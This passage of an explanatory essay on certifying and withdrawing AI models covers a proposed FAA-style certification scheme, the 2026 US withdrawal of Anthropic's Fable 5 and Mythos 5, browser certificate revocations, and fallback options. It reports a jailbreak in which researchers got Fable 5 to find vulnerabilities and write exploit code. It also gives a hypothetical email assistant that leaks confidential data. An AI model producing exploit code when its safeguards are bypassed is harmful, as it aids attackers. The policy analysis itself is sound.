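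*Certified Safe* (2024) tells this story in support of a similar system for the most capable AI models, based mainly on how the FAA certifies types of aircraft. It would work as follows:

1. A developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to start. It describes the model, how capable it expects the model to become, and the safety and security measures during training.
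2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer may use it, with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

The card would make later decisions easier because a regulator could compare what the model is doing with what the card allows. For example, if a card allowed an email assistant to write drafts, letting it send them would clearly need new approval. The EU scheme covers particular high-risk uses, whereas this one would cover a general model before anyone knew all its uses.

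The analogy with aircraft is weaker than the proposal suggests. *Certified Safe* calls the FAA process "remarkably successful" because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Engineers also know much more about why planes crash than about why AI models misbehave. *Certified Safe* accepts that the list of requirements and the experiments would be hard to get right. It adds that a developer might secretly use an unapproved model inside the company, where revoking permission to sell it would have little effect.

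### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take two AI models away from their users. This is the closest case to the revocation of an AI safety certificate, but what the government withdrew was a permission. No law required a certificate before the models went on sale, and officials did not claim to be cancelling one.

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for a small group of trusted organisations doing defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls, rules on what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the US.

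#### The reasons and the notice

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not give the evidence behind this concern. Officials separately told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

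The jailbreak came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could check it because those models were publicly available.

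The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that took effect the day it arrived. But according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused an earlier government request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Even if Sacks is right, an informal request is a weak procedure. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release a few days earlier.

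The order's legal basis is doubtful. Export controls cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model. The government might reply that a rival could train a copy on enough answers, but under its own rules, merely potential access to technology is not a release. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, because some answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build cyberweapons. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if they already covered it.

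#### The effect on customers

The order named only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the company could have kept many users online if it had collected their nationalities. That would have meant holding sensitive data about hundreds of millions of people in case of such an order.

The shutdown also affected people working on safety. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who might have helped fix the flaw.

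Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). This seems exaggerated. Fable 5 had been available for three days, Anthropic's older models still worked, and any competitor using Fable 5 had lost it too. A withdrawal after two years, when companies had built products around the model, would have done far more damage.

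#### The terms of return

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick could change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

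In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change".

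Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5's users are told, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

A narrower order could probably have achieved much the same. The government could have given written reasons and required Anthropic to block the technique within a few days, with a full shutdown if the company refused. An immediate shutdown would have been justified if the jailbreak had given attackers a dangerous new ability, but the public evidence does not show that it did. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. These are sensible criteria for a regulator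 too, but the companies whose models are being judged should not set the threshold.

A company cannot plan for a standard like "circumstances change." Anthropic wants any power to block releases to follow a fair and transparent process set out in law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that four months later, the government had still not published its framework for the most advanced models.

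### Why is a widely used certificate hard to withdraw?

In principle, popularity shouldn't protect a dangerous product, because having more users increases both the number of people it harms and the number disrupted by its withdrawal. But the disruption is certain and brings immediate complaints, whereas the harm may never happen. A small vendor's customers can also switch to a rival, but there may be no rival with room for all the customers of a very large vendor.

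The makers of web browsers faced this problem with Symantec, a security company that issued website certificates. In March 2017, Google's Chrome team accused it of failing to properly check at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec said the true number was 127 and that nobody had come to harm. In 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates. If browsers had rejected all of Symantec's certificates at once, people would have seen security warnings on a large share of the web, mostly on sites whose owners had done nothing wrong.

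The browser makers therefore removed trust in stages. A competitor, DigiCert, bought the business and took over issuing new certificates in December 2017. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it began rejecting the remaining old ones. Mozilla planned to do the same in Firefox in October, but more than 1% of the million most popular websites still had an affected certificate, so it postponed the change until December, more than a year after the plan was announced.

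The staged approach kept most of the web working, but browsers went on accepting certificates from an issuer they no longer trusted. This was a reasonable risk because the main complaint was poor checking. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a much smaller Dutch issuer, and used a false certificate to spy on people in Iran. Browsers started to reject DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt the following month. Its small size made rejecting its certificates easier, but the attack was also far more serious than what Google found at Symantec, so the two cases don't show how much size alone mattered.

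A similar problem might arise with AI if thousands of certified products ran on one model. Withdrawing the model's certificate would raise doubts about all of them at once, and there might not be enough assessors to recheck them. A regulator could prepare by requiring large certificate holders to have a tested replacement ready, and by starting to plan before one company becomes too important to lose its certificate.

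### Models that nobody can recall

In 1937, FDA inspectors could collect the poisonous medicine, but nobody knows where all the copies of an open-weight model are. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work in the right places.

Withdrawing the certificate of an open-weight model can still have some effect. Websites can stop offering the download, cloud companies can refuse to run the model, and regulators can suspend certificates for products built on it. A hospital would probably stop using the model, but a criminal with a copy would not. The developer can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it.

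An issuer therefore has to be more careful before the weights are released. It could first certify the model for use on the developer's own servers, where withdrawal still works, and consider certifying the release of the weights only after months of experience. Honest users who need to run the model privately would have to wait, so this approach makes sense mainly for models that could do severe damage.

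### What can customers use in the meantime?

An issuer or regulator that withdraws a certificate also has to choose what happens to the people who rely on the product.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | Severe harm is likely before anyone can fix the system | People lose a service they need, or replace it with something worse |
| Restricted mode | The danger comes from one function or one group of users | The restriction fails, or blocks honest work |
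| Earlier model | An older version has a good record and can do the job | It has the same flaw, or makes new mistakes in products designed for its successor |
| Timed transition | The issuer or its paperwork is at fault, with no sign of immediate danger | An unsafe system keeps running, and customers ignore the deadline |

A restricted mode is the obvious choice for the email assistant. The vendor can stop it from sending emails but still let it write drafts, so customers lose only some convenience. Restricting it this way is less suitable if the fault also occurs during drafting, for example if the assistant leaks confidential information while searching the web.

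Falling back to an earlier model can cause almost no disruption. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, the software company Cosmic automatically moved its customers' AI agents to Opus 4.8, and Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports no downtime. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until customers switched them back, so anyone who missed the announcement might have used the older model for months without noticing.

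An earlier model isn't necessarily a safer fallback. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 could find the same software vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government when Fable 5 found them. Moving customers to Opus 4.8 took away Fable 5's other abilities, but not the behaviour in the Amazon report. An issuer should therefore test the fallback for the fault that led to the withdrawal, and check that the fallback's own certificate covers the customer's use.

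Deciding how quickly to stop using an AI system is hardest for a hospital that relies on one to decide which patients need urgent care. If the software starts to miss heart attacks, patients could die during a six-month transition. But a sudden shutdown could also kill people if there are too few nurses to assess everyone by hand. The hospital could keep using the software to rank patients while a nurse checks everyone it marks as low priority, and bring in extra staff so that it can switch the software off within days. This works only if nurses still practise assessing patients without the software, so the issuer could ask the hospital to hold a drill before granting the certificate.
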